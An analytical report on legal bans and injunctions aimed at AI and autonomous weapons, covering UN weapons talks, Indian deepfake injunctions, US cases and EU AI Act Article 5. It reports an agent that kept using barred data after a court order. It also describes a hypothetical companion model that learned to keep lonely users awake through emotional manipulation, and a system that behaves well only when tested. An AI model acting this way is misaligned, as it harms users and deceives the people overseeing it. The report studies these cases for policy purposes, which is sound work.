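Autonomous weapons also create a problem of accountability. Humanitarian law places duties on states and people, and a war crime usually requires intent or something close to it. If an autonomous drone mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle, the operator did not intend to hit a bus, and the programmer may have written the software years earlier in another country. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) reports the view of institute researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz that the proposals before the review conference would not solve this problem.

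Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It considers existing law sufficient, wants each state to choose its own form of human control, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. Greater accuracy could have that effect in some settings, but Russia offered no figures. The United States took a milder position, asking for more time to work out how existing law applies. India said that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. These governments have a point about existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Much of the expert group's text restates that law, and Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations.

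It has become harder to argue that autonomous weapons can't be defined. The United States said that a definition had "long eluded us" and praised the one adopted in September as flexible and clear. Serious ambiguities remain, but a treaty could narrow them with examples and exclusions.

Both sides also argue about a technology whose use is hard to establish. The Asser Institute recounts an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*, a Norwegian news report from August 2026, states that nobody has confirmed an attack on people by a weapon that chose its own targets. The Bakhmut account depends heavily on a manufacturer with an interest in the claim, but critics would have trouble disproving it because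 a drone's wreckage may not show who or what picked the target.

### Why the lasers were easier to ban

The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it also applied in 1995. Any major power could have blocked Protocol IV then, but none objected strongly enough to do so.

Military value explains much of that difference. Blinding lasers did a job that other weapons already did, while autonomy solves a problem that armies in Ukraine face every day. Jamming cuts the link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that can finish the attack alone still hits its target. Lex International, quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), lists the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. All four have large or technically advanced armed forces.

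States can still ban useful weapons. When CCW talks failed to prohibit anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states negotiated a treaty outside the CCW and completed it the next year. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate outside the CCW. But South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the talks between forums, and a treaty without the leading military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

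Ease of definition explains less of the difference between the two cases than it seems to. Protocol IV defines blindness precisely, but a maker can get around the words "specifically designed" by describing a laser as a weapon against sensors, as the US Army did. The Army cancelled its laser anyway. Members agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in September and still refused to negotiate in November. They may have found the definition easy to accept because it had no legal effect. If a ban had depended on it, they would probably have found it much harder to agree on the wording.

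Violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to detect than violations of the ban on blinding lasers, mainly because autonomy depends on software. Lasers also have lawful and unlawful versions, but a blinding laser is a physical device that causes recognisable injuries. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. Inspecting the drones in a warehouse would reveal little about how an army meant to use them, because the army could install the targeting software the day before an attack and delete it the day after. Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, has lasted without inspectors, so a ban does not always need them, but states have had little reason to violate that one.

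## Court orders against future AI uses and unknown defendants

Unlike a treaty, a court's injunction can bind people who never agreed to it, sometimes within days and before they can reply. Judges usually direct an injunction at a known defendant over a known act. Over the past two decades, Indian judges have extended such orders to unidentified people and to websites and films that do not yet exist. American judges work under stricter rules and mostly reach unknown people through the companies whose services they use.

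### From cable pirates to deepfakes

In 2002 the broadcaster Taj Television held the Indian rights to the football World Cup and expected cable operators to show the matches without paying. It could not name most of them in advance, so the Delhi High Court gave it an order that also covered unnamed operators. Lawyers call this a John Doe order, after the name American courts give an unidentified party. Indian cases often use the name Ashok Kumar instead, as in *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), a cricketer's suit in the same court against social media accounts, shops and online platforms.

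When a court blocked a pirate film website, its owners could reopen it at a slightly different address, as a "mirror" of the old one. In 2019 the Delhi High Court responded with the dynamic injunction, which let film companies ask a court official to extend a block to new mirrors without starting another lawsuit. In 2023 the court granted Universal and other studios a "dynamic+" injunction, which protects films and shows as soon as the studios make them.

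These orders cover future events but involve little guesswork. Anyone can compare a mirror site with the original, and a pirated copy of next year's film will infringe copyright in the same way as a pirated copy of last year's.

Judges then used the same methods to protect celebrities from imitation, where unlawful conduct is harder to define. According to the website of the Isha Foundation, an Indian spiritual organisation that has itself won such an order, a 2022 order for the actor Amitabh Bachchan applied to the world at large and to future media such as the metaverse. In 2024 the Bombay High Court ruled for the singer Arijit Singh, finding that offering an AI tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. Most such orders forbid certain uses of AI, but this one restricted the tool itself. It therefore comes closest to banning a capability,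 although the tool already existed.

### Two orders on a famous person's likeness

In December 2024 the Isha Foundation discovered that strangers were using AI to fake the voice and image of its founder, Jagadish Vasudev, a spiritual teacher known as Sadhguru. One defendant was a website that carried false news of his arrest and directed readers to an investment scheme. Others used him to sell a hair product and a book about pregnancy. Thirty-seven defendants were YouTube accounts that posted speeches in an imitation of his voice.

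On 30 May 2025, Justice Saurabh Banerjee granted an interim order in the Delhi High Court case *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr. v. Igor Isakov & Ors* (2025). The order applies while the lawsuit continues. Nobody appeared for the people behind the fakes. The table compares this order with an earlier one that the same court granted to a film actor in *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023).

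| | Anil Kapoor, September 2023 | Sadhguru, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known defendants under the ban | 16 sellers, websites and account holders | 41 websites and accounts |
| Unknown people | May not spread the videos at 44 listed links | Face the same general ban as the known defendants |
| Technologies | Tools "such as" AI, machine learning, deepfakes, face morphing and GIFs (short looping images) | "any technology such as Artificial Intelligence", in any medium, format or platform |
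| Later infringers | The government must block further links to pornographic videos of the actor | The plaintiffs can add new websites and accounts by naming them in a sworn statement |
| Platforms and internet providers | Must take down the listed links immediately | Must suspend accounts and disclose who runs them |

The Sadhguru order needs no amendment when a new imitation technique appears, because it describes the forbidden result and mentions AI only as an example. But its wording makes it hard for people outside the case to tell what is allowed. It forbids using Sadhguru's name, image or voice without written permission "in any manner that amounts to violation" of his rights, so a comedian planning a parody would have to know Indian case law to work out whether the order applied.

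Suppose a new YouTube channel using a clone of Sadhguru's voice appears two months after the order. His lawyers name the channel in a sworn statement, and Google, which owns YouTube, must suspend it and disclose its subscriber details, which the lawyers can use to sue the owner by name. The owner has no say before the suspension. For a single fake video, the lawyers can ask Google to remove it within 36 hours, and if Google has doubts, they can take the matter to the judge. The plaintiffs therefore decide first what breaks the order, and the judge becomes involved only if Google disagrees.

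Justice Banerjee called this a dynamic+ injunction and relied on the film cases. He wrote of websites streaming "copyrighted content", although the case was about faked endorsements and speeches. The comparison with piracy works for a fraudulent website that reopens under another name, but less well for a new video by a new person, because somebody must decide whether that video is a fraud, a joke or a news report.

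### Platforms complied, but the fakes continued

The platforms mostly complied with the court's order. When the Delhi High Court took up the case again on 14 October 2025, lawyers for X, Meta, Google and the government reported that their clients had done so. Google had also removed further links at the plaintiffs' request.

Four and a half months after a court order meant to spare the plaintiffs from chasing each infringer, they were still searching for new fakes and reporting them. Sadhguru's lawyers complained that misleading advertisements were still running on YouTube, and India TV's *Delhi HC orders Google to use its technology against ads* (2025) describes deepfake advertisements about his supposed arrest. Google had argued that it needed the web address of each item before it could act. Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora told Google to use its own technology to try to find and remove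 identical or similar material, or to explain in a sworn statement why it could not.

The people who make the fakes are harder to reach than the platforms. By April 2024, seven months after Anil Kapoor's order, ten of the named defendants had received the court papers but filed no defence, according to the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2024). The court made the ban on them permanent, but Kapoor dropped his claim against them for damages and costs, so the ruling cost them nothing unless they later broke the ban. Two others settled. A defendant accused of using AI to turn the actor into Disney characters had never appeared in court.

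Plaintiffs in these cases often want the material removed more than they want money. In the Delhi High Court's *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026), a heart surgeon who had sued over the misuse of his identity dropped any claim to damages and costs almost two years after winning an interim order. This is sensible for someone who wants a fake medical advertisement taken down, but it does little to deter other anonymous advertisers.

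### Lawful material in the same net

The court records suggest in several places that these orders also affect innocent people or lawful speech. For example, X removed a post as ordered but told the court that it was satire. Sadhguru's lawyers replied that the post's author was promoting a product. The judge did not have to decide who was right, because the post was already gone and the plaintiffs no longer insisted on learning the author's name.

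In Kapoor's case, most of the 44 listed links led to merchandise or YouTube clips, but the list also included a blog post from 2014, a discussion thread on a fan forum and several pages of GIFs. Justice Prathiba Singh wrote that the law protects satire, parody and genuine criticism, but gave no reasons for individual links. One defendant, a clothing shop, later said it had never posted the picture it was accused of using and had asked the marketplace website to remove it. The 2023 order also transferred three internet addresses to Kapoor before their registered owners could answer his claim. In 2024 another judge called the transfer an inadvertent error and reversed it.

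These incidents cannot show how often platforms remove lawful material, and people whose posts vanish rarely hire a lawyer to get them back. But by August 2026 a judge of the same court, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani, was openly worried about such removals. The actor Janhvi Kapoor had asked for action against 6,884 links. Bhambhani found her requests too broad and refused to ban fan pages, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of obscene content on Janhvi Kapoor*. He declined to issue a blanket order and told her lawyers to sort the links into pornography, direct commercial use of her identity, and everything else, as the Delhi High Court recorded. *Delhi High Court Refuses Blanket Takedown Order* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that he did order the removal of vulgar material.

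That request for a list seems to have influenced a similar suit by the actor Khushi Kapoor, who had the same lawyers but a different judge. SpicyIP's *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)* (2026), an analysis on an Indian intellectual property blog, notes that Kapoor's lawyers limited their immediate request to about 170 links, and hints that they had learned from the first hearing. If so, the plaintiffs had been asking for far more than they urgently needed because no judge had made them justify each item.

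Justice Bhambhani also kept the useful part of a dynamic injunction in a suit by Alakh Pandey, founder of the tutoring company PhysicsWallah. He let internet providers check whether a new website was a mirror of one he had already ruled against, but they could not decide for themselves whether a site deserved blocking, according to Srivastava in *Personality rights cannot be used to stifle freedom of expression, satire*. A technician can identify a mirror, but a judge still has to decide whether a new video is unlawful.

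Other judges on the court still grant interim protection against AI fakes, as one did for the actor Kriti Sanon in November 2026. But Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026) describes a general move toward narrower orders.

### American limits on whom and what an order covers

An American federal court could not issue the Sadhguru order in the same form. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. The injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else acting in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. In 1930 the appeals judge Learned Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". Someone who later clones the same voice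 independently does not violate the injunction, though they may break another law. If the order restricted speech, the defendant could also challenge it as a prior restraint.

The rule does allow orders about the future when the defendant is known and the description is exact. In the 1980s a television station in Atlanta sued a business that taped its news programmes and sold clips to people who appeared in them. A federal appeals court allowed an injunction covering broadcasts the station had not yet made. The business could easily obey because it knew which channel to stop taping.

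In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of infringing copyright by training on song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial, to stop Anthropic from training future models on any lyrics they owned or controlled. They did not ask Anthropic to retrain or withdraw existing models.

Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers' request on 25 March 2025. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, a law firm's analysis of the ruling, identifies the request's unclear scope as a central problem. The publishers had not told the court how many songs the order would cover, and the number seemed to keep growing. They also gave Anthropic no definite way to identify their lyrics. Publishers buy and sell songs, and a web page that quotes a lyric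 seldom names the lyric's owner. Anthropic could therefore filter its training data carefully and still be in contempt of the order.

Even with a complete list of songs, the publishers would have had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. Judge Lee found that the damage to their reputation seemed to come mainly from what Claude wrote, and that they had not proved training reduced their licence fees. Even if it had, they had not shown that damages would be inadequate. She did not decide whether training on lyrics was lawful.

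The publishers and Anthropic had already agreed on a different rule for future models when they settled their dispute over Claude's answers. In that settlement, which Judge Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its existing filters against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. The publishers can check this by asking a new model for a song's lyrics, but they have no comparable way to check what Anthropic used in training unless a court makes it open its records.

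The lawsuit continued after the request for an injunction failed. In October 2025 Judge Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was also responsible for infringement by Claude's users, but she did not let them add allegations that the company had downloaded pirated songbooks. They made those allegations in a separate lawsuit in January 2026. Neither the ruling nor the new lawsuit revived the request for an order on future training.

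### Reaching unknown people through known companies

American courts issue orders against unidentified defendants, and these orders work best when the defendants depend on companies that a judge can name. In 2025 Google sued the unknown operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million infected devices that they controlled remotely. The operators used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to other criminals.

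In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York forbade a botnet's unnamed operators to run it anywhere in the world. Criminals who hide their names are unlikely to obey, so the order works mainly through its instructions to other companies. The operators sent commands to infected devices through particular internet addresses. The court told the registries that manage those addresses to help put them under Google's control, normally within three to five business days. It also let Google ask hosting companies to block traffic, shut down the operators' servers and preserve records that might reveal their identities. The hosting companies were not to warn anyone until they had finished.

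Criminals can move to new addresses, as film pirates do. To add one to the official list, Google must ask the court. This requirement is stricter than the Sadhguru order's, under which a sworn statement from the plaintiffs is enough. The difference is smaller in practice, because Google can also send hosting companies a supplemental request to block any address the operators move to.

Parts of the order are looser than Rule 65(d) suggests they should be. It refers to the botnet "described in Google's moving papers" and prohibits "any similar activity that inflicts harm on Google, Google's customers, or the public". A defendant with a lawyer would probably have challenged both phrases, but these defendants were in hiding. The vagueness did little damage because nobody has a lawful reason to operate a botnet of hacked devices. The same wording in an order against AI developers would threaten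 much ordinary work.

A court could use this method against an AI service whose owners are unknown if the service needs a hosting company, an internet address or a payment processor. It would not work against a model that people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers, because no outside company can switch off those copies.

### When an AI agent keeps working after the order

An order can also fail because the defendant's software keeps running without him. In 2026 the marketing agency Capconvert sued a former employee, Benjamin Brown, whom it accused of using its confidential information to build a competing company. A federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction for urgent cases. The order barred Brown from using Capconvert's information. It also barred him from using any AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own)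 "developed, trained, or prompted" with that information.

Brown admitted that his agents went on using the information after the order. He said that he had told the agent to stop working and to disable its scheduled jobs, but that a background process had kept running. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge rejected this defence on 28 July. Brown had a duty not to use such agents, and the judge wrote that his attempt to separate their conduct from his own "rings hollow". His argument that he was a layman also failed, because nothing suggested he had asked an expert whether his instructions would work.

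The judge found a violation but did not yet impose a final penalty, and ordered Brown to explain why the court should not hold him in contempt. The reasoning fits the usual American rule that a person can be in civil contempt without meaning to disobey. It makes an owner responsible for checking that an agent has stopped, which is reasonable when the owner can cut off the agent's access to the data. It would be harsher on someone who had lost control of an agent running on other people's computers.

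An order about training data is much easier to enforce when the defendant can identify the data and the court can have someone inspect the machines. The order against Brown covered every agent that had learned from certain material, which sounds as broad as the request that failed against Anthropic, but Brown was in a good position to know which of his agents had worked with his former employer's files. Capconvert's expert could also study how the agents had been built and what they could still access.

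### Proving a catastrophe before it happens

Sadhguru, Google and Capconvert could all cite something that had already happened. Justice Banerjee expected more fake videos because so many were already online, and Google could show the New York court a botnet that was already operating. A government trying to stop an unreleased AI model would have no such record.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on overriding state laws, which is separate from the court requirement.

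Before release, a model's capabilities would be the easiest thing to prove. If testers watch the model break into a well-defended practice network, a judge can be confident that it has that ability. A failed attempt proves less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. The government would also need access to the model, and the company might be the only one that could provide it.

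Whether a model's dangerous ability would lead to a catastrophe depends on people outside the company. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The company replies that its filters block such requests, that the remaining steps require laboratory skill and that nobody is known to be planning an attack. A judge could accept the testers' whole report and still find that the government had not proved its case. The case might become stronger once criminals began to use the model, but an order would then come too late to retrieve any copies the company had let people download.

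Much would depend on how judges read "imminent". If only the risk must be imminent, a release planned for next week might be enough, since the risk would begin then. If the catastrophe itself must be imminent, hardly any unreleased model would meet the test. Judges might also look to the ordinary rule for preliminary injunctions, which requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible. That rule is a poor fit for rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening is unlikely, but many people would think that chance a good reason to delay a product.

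A demanding test protects companies from officials who would halt a release on a hunch, and it makes the government put its evidence before an independent judge. But it places the burden of proof on the side that knows less about the model. American drug law instead requires a manufacturer to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A similar rule for AI would make a company with an untested model wait, while Anthropic's draft would let it go ahead unless the government first proved the danger.

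## The practices banned by the EU AI Act

The European Union makes companies meet safety rules before they sell products such as toys and medical devices, and its AI Act of 2024 extends this approach to AI. Most of the Act sets conditions for selling and using AI systems, but Article 5 bans some practices because legislators considered them incompatible with fundamental rights. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

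### Existing practices and anticipated ones

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The table gives the main limits on each, as described in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. It also gives the situation when legislators wrote the Act between 2021 and 2024.

| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban | Situation when legislators wrote the Act |
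|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm | Deceptive app design was common, but subliminal AI was largely hypothetical |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation | Same harm test | Older forms existed, such as predatory advertising |
| Social scoring | Must lead to treatment that is unjustified or based on unrelated conduct | No EU country gave everyone a general score, but agencies scored people for narrower purposes |
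| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Police forces had tried related tools |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Covers images from the internet and security cameras | In commercial use |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses | On sale |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Allows labelling of lawfully acquired data | Researchers had demonstrated it |
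| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allows searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of certain threats | Police had run trials |

Legislators could describe face scraping because Clearview AI, an American firm, was already doing it. The company had collected billions of photographs from websites and sold police the ability to search them. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million in 2022 under data-protection law, so Article 5's ban on face scraping mostly confirmed their existing view that the practice was illegal.

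The ban on social scoring was motivated more by fear of a future system. Its supporters often pointed to China, where they expected the government to give every citizen a single score, although the Chinese authorities had mainly built blacklists and local pilot schemes. The EU ban also applies to less ambitious systems. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, it bars a welfare agency from scoring people using unrelated personal data such as their origin or race.

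Subliminal manipulation was the most speculative of the eight banned practices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, which suggests that virtual reality and machine-brain interfaces could make it easier. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that secretly trains players to reveal their bank details while they control it with a headset that reads brain activity. Center for Data Innovation's *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022) quotes Rostam Neuwirth, a scholar who supported the ban, as admitting that it was difficult "to point to or even conceive of a concrete AI system" that used such techniques. Neuwirth still thought a ban would draw attention to the danger and encourage caution.

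The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which brought the ban much closer to covering products people already use.

### The manipulation ban applied to a companion app

Suppose a company in Lisbon sells a voice companion to lonely adults and has trained the model to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The model has learned, though no engineer planned this, that if it sounds sad when a user says goodnight, the user stays for another 20 minutes on average. Of the app's 100,000 users, a few hundred now sleep about four hours a night.

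The EU AI Act bans a manipulative AI system only if it meets four conditions. Someone must sell, supply or use the system in the EU. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they choose something they otherwise would not have. The changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as a fifth condition.

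The app meets the first condition once it is on sale, and would even if it were free. The company's position before launch is less certain. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Engineers could therefore study the sad voice in a laboratory, but a trial with volunteers at home would need to follow the Act's rules. The guidelines also treat "in-house development" as a way of putting a system into service, which is hard to reconcile with the research exemption, as another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series points out.

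The Act does not define the terms that determine whether the sad voice is a banned technique. Psychologists usually call a stimulus subliminal when it is too faint or brief for people to notice, and the recital refers to stimuli "beyond human perception". Users can hear the app's voice, but the guidelines also include influence whose workings or effects people do not notice, so the voice might qualify on that reading.

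The company might still have used a "purposefully manipulative" technique, even though nobody there intended to manipulate users. The Commission applies that phrase to systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from a badly chosen reward, as happened here. It exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. The company would argue that the sadness was incidental, and a regulator would reply that the company had rewarded the model for keeping people talking.

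The third condition is hard to test. The company can compare users who hear the sad voice with users who hear a neutral one and measure how much longer they stay. This shows that the voice affects behaviour, but not that it impaired anyone's ability to decide, since a good joke might keep people talking just as long. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test borrowed from consumer law. If the app adapts to each user, they may consider individual users instead.

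The company also has to judge whether lost sleep is significant harm. The Commission lists insomnia among the physical effects of psychological harm, and tells regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible effects usually count for less unless they happen often. The Commission gives no number or percentage, so the company cannot work out whether a few hundred badly affected users out of 100,000 are enough. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, also calls "significant harm" ambiguous.

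Even the causal link is uncertain, because lonely people often sleep badly anyway, and people who cannot sleep may talk to the app for company. But the regulator can act without proof of injury if harm is reasonably likely.

The company's best defence would be to change the product. It could stop rewarding long conversations, add a bedtime reminder and check on its heaviest users. Under the Commission's reading, whether the ban applies depends partly on such precautions, so the ban works partly like a duty of care. This is reasonable for a model whose makers cannot fully predict its behaviour, but it means a developer cannot tell from the ban's wording alone whether a product is illegal.

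### What the guidelines settle

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. An official quoted by BusinessWorld said they were meant to give companies and regulators legal certainty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can break the manipulation ban without intending to manipulate anyone. The bans apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, including those released under a free, open-source licence. Providers must take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse, but the Commission accepts that they cannot always know what customers are doing. For example, the maker of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions may not know whether an employer is using it on staff. The maker should forbid that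 use in its terms and act if it learns of a violation.

A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves fairly clearly reaches the threshold for significant harm. A chatbot that occasionally invents facts usually does not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health care.

The guidelines also describe an AI system that learns to recognise when people are testing it, behaves well during the test and resumes the unwanted behaviour afterward. The European Commission says this may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely. The system would be deceiving its testers, who might then approve it for release when they otherwise would not have. Article 5 could therefore cover a problem that worries AI safety researchers, although legislators wrote the ban mainly to protect consumers. Regulators would still have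 to discover the deception, which an ordinary test would not reveal.

How broadly to read the bans is also disputed. The Commission says that regulators should interpret them narrowly because the fines are so high. *EU AI Act unpacked #24*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Commission's own interpretation as "notably broad" and advises companies to be vigilant. Both positions are understandable, since the guidelines call for a narrow reading in principle but repeatedly leave the result to a case-by-case assessment.

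### Late enforcement and a new ban

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that governments were still naming them. Under a draft Irish law published in February 2026, for example, the central bank would handle banned practices in financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission those in employment, and the media and data-protection regulators would share others. Each body knows its own field, but a person harmed by a chatbot may struggle to work out where to complain.

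Sources give different dates for when Article 5 became enforceable. The Future of Privacy Forum says August 2025, while the Commission's report gives August 2026. The difference seems to come from the Act's staggered timetable. Its chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, and its chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities their investigative powers, applied from August 2026.

A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This is weak evidence that companies were obeying, since the authorities' main powers did not apply for the first 18 months. Some of the banned practices also break data-protection law, and regulators had already punished companies for them under that law. A company that stopped scraping images of faces in 2025 might have done so because of the older law.

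For the May 2026 report, the first of the annual reviews that the Act requires, the Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from news coverage. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to banned practices to need a closer look. One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, which would have been close to a ban on a dangerous capability. The Commission thought that other EU laws probably covered the risk and decided only to monitor it.

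The review found a gap in the bans. People were using AI to make sexual images of children and fake nude images of real people without their consent, and the manipulation ban did not apply because the systems did not manipulate the victims into doing anything. Legislators had left out this use, one of the most common abuses of image generators, although they had spent years discussing brain interfaces.

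Closing the gap required new legislation, because the Commission cannot amend Article 5 by itself. Legislators used a bill already under discussion, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act and delay some of its other duties. The proposal did not change the bans, but governments and members of the European Parliament asked to add one on nude deepfakes. Parliament approved the amended bill in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

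The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It also covers realistic material showing an "identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Violations carry the highest level of fine.

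The process took just over a year from the Commission's proposal, which is quick for EU legislation, but Britain banned reproductive cloning in 19 days. It also depended on a bill that happened to be available. The new ban is easier to apply than the one on manipulation because it describes a visible result. A regulator can look at an image and ask the person in it whether they consented, without measuring anyone's state of mind.

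### Bans in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's bans with those of 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. The paper covers rules on general-purpose AI in laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills published by 30 July 2026, but excludes defence and national security.

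They generally counted each relevant section of a document as one provision and found 127 that prohibit something. They then recorded what each provision targets, whether it is absolute or has conditions, and whether it specifies a way to detect violations. AI tools helped extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The totals include non-binding advice and bills that may never pass, so a country with many provisions does not necessarily have strict rules.

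Of the 127 prohibitions, 39 (31%) are absolute. The rest are conditional bans, temporary bans or milder restrictions. The EU accounts for 29 prohibitions, which is more than Article 5 contains because the researchers counted separate provisions and included documents such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All but one use plainly prohibitory wording, such as "shall not", but about 90% of the 29 are conditional. For example, the ban on emotion recognition at work is firmly worded but does not apply to medical or safety uses.

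Absolute bans are the least likely to specify a means of detection; 27 of the 39 specify none. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. The rest usually rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only about eight specify an outside monitor, such as a certification body or the police.

Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans usually appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary police work or concern for reputation. Few criminal laws specify how the police should find offenders, so a law without a detection clause may still be enforceable. The missing clause matters more when victims do not know they have been harmed. Someone who finds a fake nude image of herself can complain, but a user of the Lisbon app may never suspect that the voice is designed to keep her awake.

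The study offers few models for a ban on a dangerous capability. Ninety of the prohibitions concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of those on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and the EU's separate compute threshold triggers duties, not a ban. Only one prohibition concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Rules on military AI might change these findings, but many are secret.

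On paper, the EU does better than most of the others because it names a means of detection for most of its prohibitions. But the researchers coded what documents say, not what authorities do, and the EU's late start shows that the two can differ widely.

### Whether the bans have deterred lawful work

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2022 that an outright ban on subliminal techniques would deter AI developers from the EU market and leave consumers worse off. It noted that people differ in what they perceive, so no universal threshold could separate subliminal messages from ordinary ones. The worked example supports its complaint about uncertainty, but there is little direct evidence to test its prediction about developers.

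The Commission's 2025 consultation provides weak evidence. It received 547 responses, 150 from companies, and most respondents did not ask it to remove any of the bans. But the questionnaire was mainly about other parts of the Act, and the Commission assumed that people who skipped the question on banned practices considered the list sufficient. Companies that had already avoided the EU would have had less reason to reply.

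The best-known delays to AI products in Europe had causes other than the bans in Article 5. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant there after the Irish data-protection regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. A week later Apple said it would hold back its new AI features, citing an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Both companies launched in the EU the following year. Article 5 had not taken effect when they announced the delays, so these cases are not evidence that its bans kept products out.

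Economists have measured the effects of data-protection law more closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the EU's privacy law led about a third of existing apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. These figures suggest that digital regulation can deter a great deal of activity, but they are a poor guide to the effects of Article 5, because the privacy law applies to almost any app that handles personal data, while the bans cover a short list of practices.

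Researchers could adapt the method that Furman and colleagues used on stem-cell funding to study lawful products similar to a banned one. Emotion recognition is a good candidate because the Act forbids it in offices and schools but permits it, with conditions, in cars and shops. Researchers would have to separate the ban's effects from those of the Act's other duties, since permitted emotion recognition still counts as high-risk.

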